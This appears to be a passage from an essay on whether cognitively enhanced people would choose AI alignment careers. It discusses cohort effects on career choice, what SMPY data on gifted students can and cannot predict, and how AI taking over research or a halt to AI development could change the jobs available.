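A large cohort could also develop its own culture, which would make its choices harder to predict. If 1,000 enhanced people each had a 2% chance of choosing alignment and decided independently, about 20 would choose it, and the number would nearly always be between 11 and 29. If they copied one another, the average could still be 20, but there might be a 10% chance that alignment became fashionable and attracted 200 of them, and a 90% chance that it attracted nobody.

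Profoundly gifted people today are usually too scattered to copy one another's career choices on a large scale, although half of recent IMO gold medallists now study at MIT. In a close-knit cohort, a respected older member or an inspiring course could influence hundreds of careers. This gives both AI companies and people who want more alignment researchers a recruiting opportunity that SMPY's data would not show.

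### Careers that may no longer exist

SMPY's profoundly gifted participants chose their university subjects around 1990, about 60 years before a child conceived in 2030 would. By 1930, another 60 years earlier, nobody had built an electronic computer, so a forecaster in 1990 who studied the students of 1930 could not have learned from them that nearly a fifth of the cohort would work in computing.

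The next change may be larger, because AI could take over research itself. If AI does most of the work in both alignment and capabilities by 2050, enhanced people will not choose between today's two careers. Some might supervise AI researchers, while others might decide what those researchers should work on or negotiate limits on them with other countries. An employer might need a hundred such people instead of ten thousand. No one could tell from current salaries and job openings who would want this work, though some older findings might still apply, such as people's tendency to leave jobs that do not match their interests.

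*Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes halting AI development first. That would keep machines from taking over the research, but it would also close the AI companies' alignment teams. Governments or charities would have to employ the enhanced researchers for years or decades, probably at salaries closer to those of civil servants or professors. The studies of finance and of biologists' pay would then be a better guide to the researchers' choices than AI companies' current salaries.
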